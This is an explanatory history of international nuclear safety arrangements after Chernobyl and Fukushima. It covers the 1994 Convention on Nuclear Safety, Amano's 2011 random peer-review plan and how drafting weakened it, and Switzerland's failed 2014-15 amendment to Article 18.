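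Experts also wrote a separate, shorter set of safety principles. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), a panel of 13 specialists who advised the IAEA, had recommended a self-contained document on basic principles for existing and future reactors of every type. The principles were optional, like the standards, but they partly answered the complaint that reactors were too different for common rules, since specialists could evidently agree on what all reactors should achieve.

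OSART teams had made their first 16 missions by early April 1987, none of them in the Soviet Union or the United States. IAEA officials hoped that "spontaneous acceptance of successful, cost-effective safety practices" would lead to an agreed level of safety. Missions became more common, but by 1991 seven countries with nuclear plants had still not received a team, and only about a fifth of the Soviet-designed reactors had been reviewed. The Agency's incident-reporting system had the same weakness, because the host country or the plant's owner decided what to report, and the reports were not public.

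In 1991 GAO recommended that the secretary of state ask other governments to give the IAEA more say in which reactors its teams reviewed. It also urged him to reconsider American opposition to compulsory standards, which had not changed since Chernobyl.

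## The Convention on Nuclear Safety of 1994

In September 1991, governments began work on a treaty on reactor safety. They adopted it in June 1994 as the Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS), and it took effect in October 1996. Its members must regulate their nuclear power plants and report to each other on how they do it. They do not have to admit foreign reviewers or follow the IAEA's safety standards.

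### Why governments returned to the subject

At the time of Chernobyl, few Western engineers had seen the inside of a Soviet-designed plant. Communist governments fell across Eastern Europe in 1989, and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, leaving new states such as Ukraine and Lithuania in charge of large reactors. Western governments could now see these plants, and the conditions alarmed them. Many of the older reactors lacked adequately trained staff and basic safety equipment, according to GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (1993), and many of the countries that ran them had no independent or effective regulator.

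The politics had also changed. The reactors that worried Austria in 1986 belonged to a superpower that could ignore Austrian concerns, but by 1992 several belonged to governments that needed Western money and equipment. Western donors were already paying to fix the most urgent faults. The leaders of the G7 industrial democracies backed the idea of a convention at their 1992 and 1993 summits, according to the U.S. Senate's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1995), the file President Clinton submitted for ratification.

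The treaty began at an IAEA conference on nuclear safety in September 1991, which member states of the European Community had proposed. Blix later credited the idea to Germany's environment minister, Klaus Töpfer. The conference concluded that safety should be "primarily enforced at national level", but that governments should also consider an "integrated international approach". The IAEA's General Conference then asked Blix to outline a treaty.

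### Principles instead of standards

The drafters decided early against detailed standards. In December 1991 a small group of experts advised Blix that the treaty should emphasise general principles and procedures over technical details, according to *International convention on nuclear safety*, an account by two IAEA officials, Jankowitsch and Flakus. The full drafting group, which was open to every member state, first met the following May, and 123 experts from 53 countries attended its third meeting. Domaratzki, an official of Canada's nuclear regulator, chaired the group.

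At their first meeting, the experts agreed to base the obligations on the Safety Fundamentals, the most general tier of the IAEA's standards. In October 1992 they agreed that the treaty should have an "incentive character", meaning it would rely on reporting and peer pressure instead of penalties. In his final report, Domaratzki listed the choice of principles "without added detailed criteria" among the fundamental compromises the group had made early on.

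GAO asked representatives of 24 countries what they wanted, and 21 preferred general principles and opposed an international enforcement body. The other three, whose countries had no nuclear plants but had neighbours that did, wanted binding technical standards and an international regulator, and two of them favoured compulsory inspections. GAO did not name the three, but of the countries on its list, only Austria, Ireland, Italy and Portugal had no plant running or under construction.

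So Germany and the Netherlands, which had both pressed for more binding standards in 1986, must have been among the 21. By 1993 compulsory standards had lost the support of Germany, their most important backer with a large nuclear industry. The interviews don't explain why Germany changed its position, but several representatives told GAO that a treaty with enforcement would discourage the countries with problem reactors from signing.

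The main argument for principles was that governments with weak safety systems could accept them. Stoiber (1994), in *Status of the International Nuclear Safety Convention (INSC)*, a memo to the heads of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), reported that some governments feared they would be "automatically in violation of the convention at the moment we sign." Stoiber, who ran the NRC's international programmes and took part in the negotiations, considered it important that governments with weak safety systems could accept the text.

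Two officials from the countries that wanted standards answered the American worry about a lowest common denominator. They told GAO that Western plants already exceeded the IAEA's standards, so a binding minimum would matter only for plants that fell below it. They were right about which plants the rule would affect, but that didn't solve the problem of getting the countries with those plants to sign. The dispute was about whether a government with a dangerous reactor would join a strict treaty, and whether signing a loose one would change how it ran the reactor.

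Western governments could have used nuclear exports and aid as leverage. In March 1994 Senator Bob Graham introduced a resolution in the US Senate calling for a treaty with effective safety standards and a ban on exporting nuclear power technology to countries that did not abide by it. Countries would then have faced the kind of pressure to comply that exists for aviation rules but not for reactor rules. Stoiber replied that the convention was meant to help countries reach an acceptable level of safety, not necessarily to punish them for failing. A ban would have had less effect on Russia, which built its own reactors, and could have cut off the equipment that the weakest plants needed. Negotiators could instead have offered more aid to countries that accepted inspection, but the records of the negotiation do not show that anyone proposed this.

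A milder option was to use the IAEA's standards as a yardstick when countries reviewed each other, without making them binding. Some opponents of binding standards supported this. The United States was among several countries that opposed it, arguing that reviewers needed experience running reactors more than they needed standards. The treaty's preamble says only that international guidelines exist and "can provide guidance".

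More than 80 countries sent delegates to Vienna in June 1994 to adopt the treaty. The conference minutes in the IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) show that Austria still wanted mandatory minimum technical standards and wanted the Agency to have a regulatory role like the one it had in safeguards. Austria's statement and GAO's interviews contradict Stoiber, who had told the NRC three weeks earlier that no state had been willing to accept a multilateral regulator. He was right, though, that the idea had little support. Austria accepted the draft as the best compromise available, and Switzerland said it preferred an imperfect convention to none.

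Iraq, which was then under intrusive UN weapons inspections, made the only formal proposal for a right to inspect. It wanted inspectors to verify that power plants met the treaty's safety requirements, and measures against any state that failed to close a plant it should have closed. In the same proposal, Iraq complained about the bombing of its own nuclear sites. The conference adopted neither the inspections nor the measures. Brazil's delegate said that the parties should develop safety through education "without mandatory or punitive measures".

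### What the treaty requires

The CNS covers only civil nuclear power plants on land and the waste and fuel facilities on the same site. India, Egypt and Iran wanted it to cover military reactors as well. Finland and Sweden promised to apply the convention's principles to their other nuclear facilities and urged other governments to do the same.

Article 5 requires each member to report before every review meeting on what it has done to meet each obligation. Belgium, Brazil, India, Israel and the United States drafted non-binding guidance on these reports. Under their draft, where "it cannot be demonstrated that a particular obligation has been met", the report should explain what the country was doing about it. This put the burden of proof on the government. The final version calls for the explanation only when a report "states that a particular obligation has not been met", so a government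 that admits no failure has nothing to explain.

Article 6 deals with existing plants, which were the reason for the treaty. While the text was still in draft, the deputy head of the IAEA's safety division had told GAO that it would be technically flawed unless it addressed the reactors with perceived deficiencies. The final article has four steps, and the wording gets weaker from one to the next:

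1. The state must review the safety of its existing plants "as soon as possible".
2. Where necessary, it "shall ensure" that operators urgently make "all reasonably practicable improvements".
3. If they cannot bring a plant up to the required level, the state "should" carry out plans to close it as soon as practically possible.
4. The timing "may take into account the whole energy context", including alternatives and the social, environmental and economic impact.

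Under Article 6, a country should plan to close reactors that it cannot reasonably upgrade, but the article sets no deadline and doesn't specify which deficiencies make a plant unacceptable. A country that gets a third of its electricity from reactors to which it cannot reasonably add containment could argue that closing them before it has built replacements would leave people without heat in winter. Turkey's delegate wanted immediate closure regardless of social or economic considerations, while Ukraine, which was still running reactors at Chernobyl, wanted the text to say that the timing "shall" take those considerations into account. Neither proposal was adopted. The US State Department later told the president that a country unable to upgrade a plant "must implement plans to shut down" the plant, which is stronger than the treaty's "should".

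Articles 7 and 8 are more concrete. Every member must have safety regulations, a licensing system, inspections and powers of enforcement, and must ban running a plant without a licence. It must give its regulator enough authority, staff and money. Article 8 also requires "an effective separation" between the regulator's functions and those of any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy, but it does not use the word "independent". A regulator can therefore be part of a ministry that also promotes nuclear power, provided the government can argue that the two functions are effectively separate.

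Several other duties are defined by each country's own rules. Article 14 requires checks that a plant meets "applicable national safety requirements", and Article 15 forbids radiation doses above "prescribed national dose limits". Turkey's delegate was disappointed that the treaty did not use international guidance on dose limits.

Article 17 requires a government planning a new nuclear plant to consult nearby members that an accident there would be likely to affect and, on request, to give them the information they need to make their own assessment. Those members cannot veto the plant, and the duty does not cover existing plants.

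Article 18 requires the design and construction of a plant to provide "several reliable levels and methods of protection" against a release, an approach engineers call defence in depth. It does not specify the number of levels or require a containment structure. Switzerland later tried to make this article more demanding, which led to the Vienna Declaration of 2015.

Articles 20 to 25 require members to attend a review meeting at least every three years and allow a majority to call an extraordinary one. Each member must have "a reasonable opportunity" to discuss the others' reports and ask for clarification, but the treaty does not explicitly require a country to answer. After each meeting, members publish a summary that they must adopt by consensus, so a country can object to wording it dislikes. Article 27 makes the debates confidential and protects commercial and security information.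 Confidentiality may help officials speak frankly about each other's plants, but it also prevents the public from checking whether they do.

Austria had wanted independent experts to examine the reports first, and the meetings to end in recommendations. The IAEA was considering asking for the smaller role of checking reports for completeness and consistency, and Stoiber told the NRC that the United States would object. The treaty limits the IAEA to organising the meetings and passing on information, unless the members agree by consensus to ask for more.

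When members disagree about what the treaty means or whether one of them has complied, Article 29 requires them to consult at a meeting. Unlike the Early Notification Convention, the treaty does not provide even an optional court or arbitrator.

The CNS makes reporting compulsory but does not reach the third level of the four-level scale. It does not reach the fourth level either, because its preamble commits countries to fundamental principles rather than "detailed safety standards". The treaty also requires more than reports. For example, a country with no licensing law would clearly be in breach of Article 7, and other governments could see that from its report. But they might not be able to prove that a country with an unsafe reactor was in breach of anything.

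### One report's way through a review

Lithuania's report to the tenth review meeting, held in Vienna from 13 to 24 April 2026, illustrates the process. Lithuania closed its last reactor at the end of 2009 and is dismantling the plant.

First, the government, usually through its regulator, writes a report on how it meets each article. Reports for this meeting were due months ahead. France's regulator submitted its report on 28 August 2025, according to ASNR's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026).

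Officials in other member countries then read the report and can send written questions. They might ask how Lithuania will keep enough experienced inspectors during decades of dismantling. The government replies in writing before the meeting.

At the meeting, the members split into groups that each mix countries with large nuclear programmes and countries with small ones or none. Lithuania presents its report to its group, takes further questions and hears the group's conclusions. These can include good practices for others to copy and challenges to work on before the next review. According to *Lithuania's success in implementing the provisions of the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published by the Lithuanian regulator VATESI, Lithuania put forward its emergency preparedness as a good practice. Other countries praised its inspections and international cooperation, and the participants agreed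 that it was properly fulfilling its obligations.

Finally, the full meeting adopts the summary by consensus. The 2026 summary noted that countries had difficulty retaining staff in the nuclear industry. Such a summary describes a problem that many countries share but may not show which country has it worst.

Lithuania was an easy case because it no longer runs a reactor. It closed its two Chernobyl-type reactors at Ignalina because the European Union made closure a condition of membership. Bulgaria and Slovakia closed their oldest Soviet-designed reactors on similar terms. Article 6 may have helped by making closure a respectable policy, but the prospect of EU membership created pressure that the CNS did not.

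### Japan's record under review

Japan is a better test because it took part in the reviews, invited foreign experts to examine its regulator, and then had a major accident. Its regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), belonged to the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. A second body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, checked NISA's work.

An IRRS team visited Japan for about a week in June 2007 and found that NISA was in effect independent of the ministry's energy-promotion arm. It suggested that the law could reflect this more clearly and recommended clarifying how NISA and the commission divided their work. The follow-up mission had not taken place by March 2011. Japan's national report of September 2010, for the review meeting the following April, also described the regulator as separate from the promoters, and described the commission as a second check.

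The commission that Japan's parliament appointed reached the opposite conclusion in 2012. It called the accident "a profoundly manmade disaster" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). For example, in 1993 the Nuclear Safety Commission considered whether plants needed protection against a long loss of all power, and asked the operators to write the justification for doing nothing.

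The inquiry found a similar failure over the sea defences. Japan's seismic guide, revised in 2006, required plants to keep their safety functions through any tsunami that could reasonably be expected, even a rare one. A foreign official reading about that rule would have had little reason to object, but the plant's defences assumed a tsunami of about 6 metres, and in 2008 a trial calculation by TEPCO gave a possible height of 15.7 metres. TEPCO put off building protection and gave NISA the figure only on 7 March 2011, four days before the earthquake. According to the inquiry, NISA and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power.

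Reviewers failed on these two problems for different reasons. It was public knowledge that NISA belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and the IRRS team knew it but judged the arrangement too kindly against the IAEA's standards. No one could have found TEPCO's tsunami calculation by reading the national report, and a team examining the regulator would probably have missed it too. The parliamentary inquiry had legal powers to demand documents, and it interviewed more than a thousand people after the disaster, when it knew where to look.

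Japan's experience weakens the case for making ordinary peer review compulsory, because Japan had invited the reviewers and they still approved of its regulator. It supports more specific measures, such as a deadline for rechecking old plants against new hazard estimates, or reviewers who can demand an operator's internal studies. Japan had begun such a recheck after revising its guide, but it set no firm deadline, and the recheck of Fukushima Daiichi was unfinished when the tsunami came.

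### Reports, attendance and the 2026 meeting

The members have mostly kept to the timetable. The entry *Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS)* lists seven regular meetings between 1999 and 2017, three years apart, and extraordinary meetings in 2009 and 2012. The pandemic delayed the eighth regular meeting, and the members combined it with the ninth in 2023. As a result, no country had to defend its report in person for six years, although the treaty allows at most three years between meetings.

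The CNS had 98 members in April 2026, according to the UK Government's *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026), and 87 attended the meeting, according to ASNR's *10th Review Meeting of the IAEA Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). The treaty says each member "shall attend", but it sets no penalty for the roughly one in nine that did not. The absentees were presumably mostly countries without reactors, for which two weeks in Vienna is a large expense. India, Israel and Brazil were already worried about the cost of the reviews in 1994. At the 2017 meeting, delegates had reports from 79 countries to discuss, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA calls for ‘commitment and vigilance’ on safety*.

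These numbers show that governments accept the duty to report. It's much harder to tell whether the reports make plants safer. In 2010 GAO surveyed the members and found that most thought the CNS had strengthened safety worldwide, but they were judging a process in which they reviewed each other. Outsiders have little evidence of their own because they cannot hear the debates and some reports are published late. The NRC, the US regulator, prepared *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026) with an industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The report was completed in August 2025 but not published until May 2026, after the meeting had ended.

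Countries also assess their own progress. Vietnam told the 2026 meeting that it had dealt with most of the recommendations from the previous reviews, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam reaffirms commitment to peaceful nuclear energy development*. It still had to develop a way to assess safety culture and finish a national network for monitoring radiation. Vietnam has no nuclear power plant yet, but its National Assembly decided in 2024 to revive a project to build one. Peer review may be most useful in cases like this, because a government can change its laws and train its inspectors much more cheaply before it has a reactor. It is unclear how much of this work Vietnam would have done anyway to prepare for a plant.

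Britain told the 2026 meeting that Russia's presence at the Zaporizhzhia plant was preventing Ukraine's authorities from regulating it effectively and from fully meeting their duties under the CNS. The treaty makes the state with jurisdiction over a plant responsible for its safety, but Ukraine cannot send inspectors past Russian troops. If Ukraine disputes this under the treaty, Article 29 provides only for consultation with Russia at a meeting of the parties.

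## The IAEA's 2011 plan for random reviews after Fukushima

On 20 June 2011, three months after the tsunami, the IAEA opened a ministerial conference on nuclear safety in Vienna. In his opening speech, its director general, the Japanese diplomat Yukiya Amano, proposed that the IAEA review one nuclear plant in ten, chosen at random, over about three years. Unlike Blix in 1986, he gave a number and a timetable, and he wanted the reviews to begin within 12 to 18 months.

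### How the random reviews would have worked

Each country would first assess the safety of all its plants against earthquakes, tsunamis and floods. IAEA teams would then review plant operations, emergency planning and the national regulator. Amano said the Agency could not realistically visit all 440 of the world's reactors in a few years, so it would review a sample. According to the IAEA's published text of his speech, he also wanted every member state to see the teams' reports, and follow-up missions to make sure plants acted on them.

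He argued that all operators would have "an additional incentive" to meet the highest standards if they knew any plant could be next. Tax audits work in the same way, since checking a few returns leads many more people to fill theirs in honestly. But an IAEA review ends in advice, not a possible fine, so the plan would have depended on operators fearing embarrassment. That made opening the reports to other governments as important as choosing plants at random.

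The plan needed no treaty because it used the Agency's existing power to review a plant when a state asks. A state can ask once, in advance, for reviews of all its plants, which Amano called "prior consent". Governments could start quickly, but, as with West Germany's 1986 plan, they could withdraw their consent as soon as the IAEA picked a plant they did not want reviewed. Countries that kept their word would have reached the third level of the four-level scale without a binding rule.

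One-tenth of 440 reactors is 44, or about 15 reviews a year over three years. OSART teams make six to eight visits a year, according to World Nuclear News, so the Agency would have needed to roughly double its number of reviews. Each visit takes about one working year of expert time, so it would have needed seven to nine more working years annually. Amano warned that the Agency would need new sources of money, but the sum would have been small compared with the cost of a reactor.

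If the IAEA had drawn a fresh 10% of plants every three years, a plant running for 30 years would have had about a 35% chance of never being picked. The IAEA could have reached every plant within 30 years by leaving out those it had already reviewed, but then operators could have relaxed after their visit. The odds also depended on whether the IAEA drew plants or reactors. Fukushima Daiichi had six reactors, so its chance of a visit in each round would have been 10% if the IAEA drew plants and about 47% if it drew reactors.

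### How much support Amano had in June

The ministers adopted a declaration on the day of Amano's speech, but diplomats had agreed the text before he spoke, in five rounds of consultations (IAEA, 2011). It recognised the benefits of periodic "high quality independent international safety expert assessments", as Tanaka and Honauer reported in *IAEA eyes random nuclear plant safety checks*. A government could accept that wording and still expect to choose which of its plants were reviewed and when. The declaration also asked Amano to draft an action plan for the Agency's meetings in September.

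When the conference closed four days later, Amano said that his proposals had "enjoyed widespread support". But in the text of those remarks, Amano (2011), *IAEA Ministerial Conference on Nuclear Safety*, the proposal on reviews has become "expanding the IAEA's programme of expert peer reviews", with no mention of random selection. The support he claimed was for five broad headings, and few governments would object to more peer reviews. His claim is therefore weak evidence that governments had accepted random selection, the part that would have changed their obligations.

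### Three drafts in August

The IAEA's staff sent member states three drafts of the plan in August and revised it after hearing from the states' diplomats. Reuters obtained all three drafts.

| Version | Reviews of plants | Wording on consent |
|---|---|---|
| Amano's speech, 20 June | One plant in ten over three years, at random | States give "prior consent" for all their plants |
| First draft, mid-August | "One nuclear power unit in ten" over three years; random choice gone | The IAEA would "organize" the reviews |
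| Second draft, about 23 August | At least one OSART mission per nuclear country in three years; one-in-ten target gone | States "commit to periodically invite peer reviews" |
| Third draft, 29 August | As in the second draft, but hosted "voluntarily" | States "strongly encouraged to voluntarily host" reviews |

Random selection was the first part of the plan to disappear. The first draft, which Dahl (2011) reported on 15 August in *U.N. atom body wants wider nuclear safety checks*, kept the target of 10% of the world's reactors but didn't explain how the IAEA would pick them. That omission removed most of the incentive, because if governments could choose which reactors to offer, they could again pick their best plants.

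The second draft weakened the plan in some ways and strengthened it in others. About 29 countries had nuclear power, so one mission each meant about 29 visits in three years, instead of 44 under the random draw. But every nuclear country would have received a team, while a country with a single reactor would have had a 90% chance of being missed by the draw. The second draft also gave priority to older plants. However, the United States could have met its share by hosting a mission at just one of its about 100 reactors. Reuters (2011) reported that missions would still take place only at a country's invitation, so a government would have been bound only by its promise to invite one.

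The third draft removed that promise. A European diplomat told Reuters, "There has been a weakening" (*UN nuclear safety proposals weakened*, 2011). The staff also deleted a sentence predicting that robust implementation would be "a significant step forward" for nuclear safety. Amano used the same phrase about the finished plan when he presented it to the UN General Assembly later that year, according to VOV, Vietnam's state radio.

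The proposal for reviewing regulators was also weakened. Under the first two drafts, the IAEA would have assessed each country's regulator every ten years. The final plan asks nuclear countries to host an IRRS mission voluntarily, "on a regular basis", with a follow-up within three years.

The IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors adopted the plan by consensus in a closed meeting on 13 September. The General Conference endorsed it unanimously on 22 September, according to Nuclear Monitor's *IAEA seeks budget for nuclear safety*. The plan's 12 headings ranged from emergency planning to research, and reviews stayed voluntary. Amano had wanted all member states to receive the review reports. The IAEA began listing on its website where and when missions had taken place, but it shared full reports only with the host country's agreement, according to the IAEA (2012).

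### Who weakened the plan

Press accounts disagree about which countries weakened the plan. On the day of his speech, Amano told reporters that European countries, Japan and the United States had accepted the idea of international peer review. He said emerging economies might be reluctant because they feared that strict safety measures would make plants more expensive to build. By the end of August, diplomats were telling Reuters that the United States, India, Pakistan and China were among the countries stressing the role of national authorities. Two weeks later, AFP's *Post-Fukushima UN 'action plan' approved* (2011) reported that diplomats mainly blamed American pressure, and a second AFP story that day added China. But Claims Journal's *Nuclear Agency's Board Adopts Safety Plan* cited a diplomat at the Board meeting who named Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Argentina as the chief opponents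 and described the United States as comfortable with the weaker text.

Some of the conflict comes from treating different claims as the same. Amano said the Americans had accepted international peer review, which they had supported on a voluntary basis since the 1980s. He did not say they had agreed to random selection or prior consent, and there is no sign that they had.

The rest comes from unnamed diplomats, some of whom represented disappointed governments and may have wanted a large country to blame. The best evidence on the American position is a public statement by the US ambassador, Glyn Davies, who told the Board that countries should first complete their national assessments, act on the results and "utilize existing instruments and programmes". American officials had argued the same after Chernobyl and during the negotiation of the CNS, so it's fairly safe to conclude that the United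 States preferred the voluntary version. It is much less certain that American pressure was decisive, since only AFP's sources put it first. All three news agencies reported that China resisted, and two reported that India and Pakistan did.

Russia's position is the hardest to classify. In August, Dahl listed Russia and France as nuclear exporters calling for stronger international steps, but a month later the diplomat at the Board counted Russia among the main opponents. Both may be right, because the Russian proposal that Lysenko described would have made governments report accidents faster but would not have put foreign inspectors inside Russian plants.

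In any case, the Board worked by consensus, so any one of these governments could have held up the text and forced Amano to drop the random reviews.

The governments that wanted more included Germany, France, Switzerland, Canada, Australia, Singapore and New Zealand. Australia, Singapore and New Zealand had no nuclear power plants, so stronger rules would have placed almost no burden on them, and Germany had just decided to close all of its plants by 2022. France's support is more surprising because in 1986 it had opposed international regulation on principle. By 2011 it was selling reactors abroad and had reason to worry that an accident at someone else's plant would ruin the market. Common rules might also have raised costs for cheaper competitors, though none of the diplomats gave that as a motive.

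### The critics and Amano's defence

Canada joined the consensus but told the Board that the plan would "be seen as a timid response by the Agency". It complained that the plan contained few new commitments and added little transparency, and said that the Agency and its members had missed a chance to reform the system. Switzerland called the plan "a considerable step backwards" from what many states had wanted in June, and later tried to amend the CNS instead. Germany's representative, Ruediger Luedeking, wanted the commitments to peer review "more clearly and stringently set out". France was also unhappy, according to diplomats who spoke to AFP. Other delegations objected that the measures had no deadlines.

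Amano conceded that governments' views had "varied in a number of areas", which AFP read as diplomatic language for serious disagreement. He defended the plan by saying that the important thing after Fukushima was to ensure transparency and build confidence, and that "it is actions, not words that count", the trade publisher Industrial Info Resources reported. This argument has some merit. If the IAEA publishes a list of governments that have invited reviewers, anyone can see which haven't, and a government may prefer inviting a team to explaining why it hasn't.

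The pressure is weaker than what Amano described in June. A government can satisfy the list with a single visit to a good plant, so the list puts no pressure on operators of bad plants. Mark Hibbs, a nuclear analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, thought the plan's points were well reasoned but told AFP there were reasons to expect countries would not carry them out, "because they have not committed themselves to it".

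### Mission numbers after 2011

Hibbs was largely right about plant reviews. OSART missions rose from an average of about six a year between April 1987 and the Action Plan to about seven a year after it. Amano's June proposal would have required 15 a year, and the second draft about ten. The IAEA (2013) had completed 175 missions since the programme began in 1982, and subtracting the 16 before April 1987 and the 15 after the Action Plan leaves 144 in about 24 years. OSART teams made seven missions to six countries in the plan's first year. They made eight missions the next year and six in the year to mid-2015. At seven or eight missions a year, the Agency could have reached only about 22 of the 29 nuclear countries by the three-year deadline, even if no country had hosted two.

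In May 2013 Amano told the World Association of Nuclear Operators that requests for OSART missions "do not appear to have increased" and that several countries had still not asked for one (Dalton, 2013, *IAEA Head Calls On Nuclear Plants To Ask For Osart Missions*). This is hard to reconcile with the IAEA's later claim, in *A.2. Enhancing the operational safety review services for nuclear power plants*, that requests had become more frequent. Requests may have increased after 2013, but the number of missions barely changed. Demand grew for other kinds of review, including those for countries planning their first reactor.

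The IRRS did better, with three missions to regulators in the year to August 2013 and nine in the year to mid-2015, plus seven follow-ups. The service began only in 2006, so there is no long earlier record for comparison. The increase can't all be attributed to the voluntary plan, because five of the nine countries (Croatia, France, Hungary, Malta and the Netherlands) belonged to the European Union, whose law already required periodic outside review of regulators.

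Several of the countries that resisted mandatory reviews still invited foreign experts when they could choose the time and place. India hosted an IRRS mission in 2015 and China hosted a follow-up in 2016. OSART teams visited the Kola plant in Russia and the Clinton plant in Illinois in the year to mid-2015.

The IAEA did not name the nuclear countries that had invited no OSART team. In August 2013, nearly two years into the three-year period, Britain was still "considering the business case" for a mission, according to the UK government's *IAEA Action Plan UK progress report Aug 2013* (2013). It was taking into account the reviews its plants already received from the World Association of Nuclear Operators, and it had an IRRS mission due the following month. The association's reviewers may well be as good as the IAEA's, but they aren't accountable to governments.

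The Agency ended the plan in 2015, after more than 1,000 activities. Denis Flory, the head of its safety department, said he believed that nuclear plants "have already become safer as a result", according to the IAEA's *Four Years of Progress*. The best evidence for this is the national assessments. Every CNS member with nuclear plants reported on how its plants would withstand extreme natural events, and operators bought mobile generators and pumps to keep reactors cool if the power failed. But national regulators had started many of these assessments before the Board adopted the plan, and the European ones were part of a separate programme of stress tests, so it is hard to tell how much the IAEA added.

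The IAEA (2015) reported that member states' interest in the reviews had "significantly increased". It also acknowledged that "a number of Member States have yet to respond" to the call to host reviews, and that others had not requested any for their older plants, although the plan had asked them to put those plants first.

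## The Swiss amendment and the Vienna Declaration of 2015

Switzerland thought the IAEA's 2011 plan was a step backwards, so it turned to the CNS, a treaty that already bound almost every country with nuclear plants. In 2012 the members agreed to look for ways to improve the treaty's review process and, if needed, to update its provisions, according to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision issuing directives to the Commission for the negotiation of amendments* (2015). In December 2013 the Swiss government proposed a new paragraph for Article 18, which covers the design and construction of plants. In February 2015 the members gave up on the amendment and adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety, a political statement that repeats much of the Swiss wording.

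### What Switzerland proposed

The new paragraph had two sentences, according to the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015). Under the first, plants "shall be designed and constructed with the objectives of preventing accidents" and, if one happened, of "mitigating its effects and avoiding releases of radionuclides causing long-term off-site contamination". Under the second, "these objectives shall also be applied to existing plants", so that governments could find and make "appropriate safety improvements".

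Long-term contamination kept people away from their homes after both Chernobyl and Fukushima. Radioactive iodine decays almost completely within three months, but caesium-137 takes 30 years to lose half its radioactivity. Article 18 did not specify how much protection was enough. The first sentence of the Swiss amendment set a test, which was that even if the fuel melted, the plant should hold back enough caesium for its neighbours to keep their land. Hans Wanner, who ran the Swiss nuclear regulator, ENSI, said that accidents like Fukushima should no longer be allowed to happen.

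Switzerland also had a more radical idea, which was to ban the construction of any more Generation II reactors, the family of designs that includes most of today's plants, according to World Nuclear News' *Regulators decide against convention change*. The idea was dropped in the early discussions because the term "Generation II" was too ambiguous to put in a treaty.

The second sentence caused most of the trouble. The designers of some 1970s reactors assumed that emergency cooling would always work. If a long power failure stops the cooling, molten fuel can break through the reactor vessel and eat into the concrete floor, while steam and gas raise the pressure in the building. The operators may have to vent the steam to keep the building from bursting, and caesium escapes with it. The owner of such a reactor could thicken the floor, filter the vent, and install backup power and pumps in a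 bunker that would survive a flood or an earthquake. Adding a core catcher, the basin in which some newer designs collect molten fuel, would be much harder because it would mean digging out the space under a finished reactor.

French operators were already doing much of this work. They were building bunkers for backup power, installing emergency cooling and reinforcing the concrete bases of their oldest reactors, according to Bloomberg's *U.S. Said to Join Russia in Blocking Fukushima Safety Response*. The work cost about €10 billion ($13 billion) for 59 reactors, while American operators expected to spend about $3 billion on portable generators and cooling reserves for about 100 reactors. That is roughly $220 million per reactor in France and $30 million in the United States, where matching the French rate would have cost about $22 billion.

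Whether the amendment would have required spending on that scale depends on how one reads it. ASN, France's nuclear regulator at the time, read it mildly. Its annual report described the objectives for new reactors as a benchmark for improving old ones "as far as is reasonably achievable". The word "appropriate" supports this reading, because a regulator could decide that a core catcher was not an appropriate improvement for a plant with ten years left to run. But "shall also be applied" has no exception for cost, and an owner of old reactors could reasonably worry about how other governments would interpret it.

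The Swiss asked for a weak form of the fourth level on the four-level scale and did not ask for the third. Their amendment would have set a binding standard for the plants themselves, but the standard described an outcome without any figures. It would therefore have been easier to apply to a new design than to prove that an old plant was in breach.

### How members can amend the treaty

Article 32 of the CNS, which the IAEA publishes with the rest of the treaty, sets out the procedure:

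1. Any member may propose an amendment for the others to consider at a review meeting or an extraordinary meeting.
2. The members at that meeting can adopt it by consensus. If they cannot, two-thirds of those present and voting can send it to a diplomatic conference, which must take place within a year. Abstentions count as votes, so they make the two-thirds harder to reach.
3. The conference must "make every effort" to reach consensus. If it fails, two-thirds of all the members, including those that stayed at home, can adopt the amendment.
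4. The amendment takes effect 90 days after three-quarters of the members have ratified it, and binds only the members that ratify.

The CNS had 77 members, so adoption by vote needed about 52 of them and entry into force needed 58 ratifications. If 58 countries had ratified without the United States, the new paragraph would have bound those 58, while American reactors stayed under the old Article 18. All 77 would still have reviewed each other's reports.

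### The vote of April 2014

The members considered the proposal at a review meeting in Vienna that ended on 4 April 2014. A comfortable majority voted to send it to a conference, according to WENRA, the association of Western European nuclear regulators, which Wanner also chaired. WENRA said the majority included all the European members and countries on other continents, with and without nuclear plants. Bloomberg reported that American officials felt the Europeans had ambushed them by calling a vote at all.

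The vote decided only whether to hold a conference, so a government could vote yes without liking the text. According to ENSI's *Switzerland achieves majority in favour of improving the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, Wanner said that the members had broadly agreed with the content but that some resisted changing the treaty. He pointed out that the CNS had its own amendment rules and that governments normally update treaties as circumstances change.

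Switzerland then started an informal working group to prepare the conference. Rafael Grossi, then Argentina's ambassador in Vienna and now the IAEA's director general, chaired it. The group met eight times between July 2014 and 5 February 2015 and heard presentations from 14 governments and the European Commission. By October 2014 no member openly questioned the content of the proposal, according to ENSI's *Switzerland is lobbying to introduce stricter safety provisions for nuclear power plants* (2014), though some had reservations.

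### The objections

**Cost and closures.** Countries with older reactors argued that the amendment would force them to shut plants because modern features would be too expensive or impossible to add, according to *A Failed Effort to Toughen Nuclear Safety Standards* (Hibbs, 2015). The United States denied that its opposition had anything to do with cost and said its own safety controls were adequate.

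The denial is hard to accept in full. Bloomberg's *EU Said to Bow to U.S. Pressure to Limit Nuclear Safety Upgrades* pointed out that American plants do not have to install new safety equipment that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission considers too expensive. An unqualified duty to apply new-plant objectives to old plants would have conflicted with that policy. American operators were also already under financial pressure from cheap natural gas. Some American politicians disagreed with the administration. Beyond Nuclear, an anti-nuclear group, reported that Senators Edward Markey and Barbara Boxer had expressed "grave concern" in a December 2014 letter.

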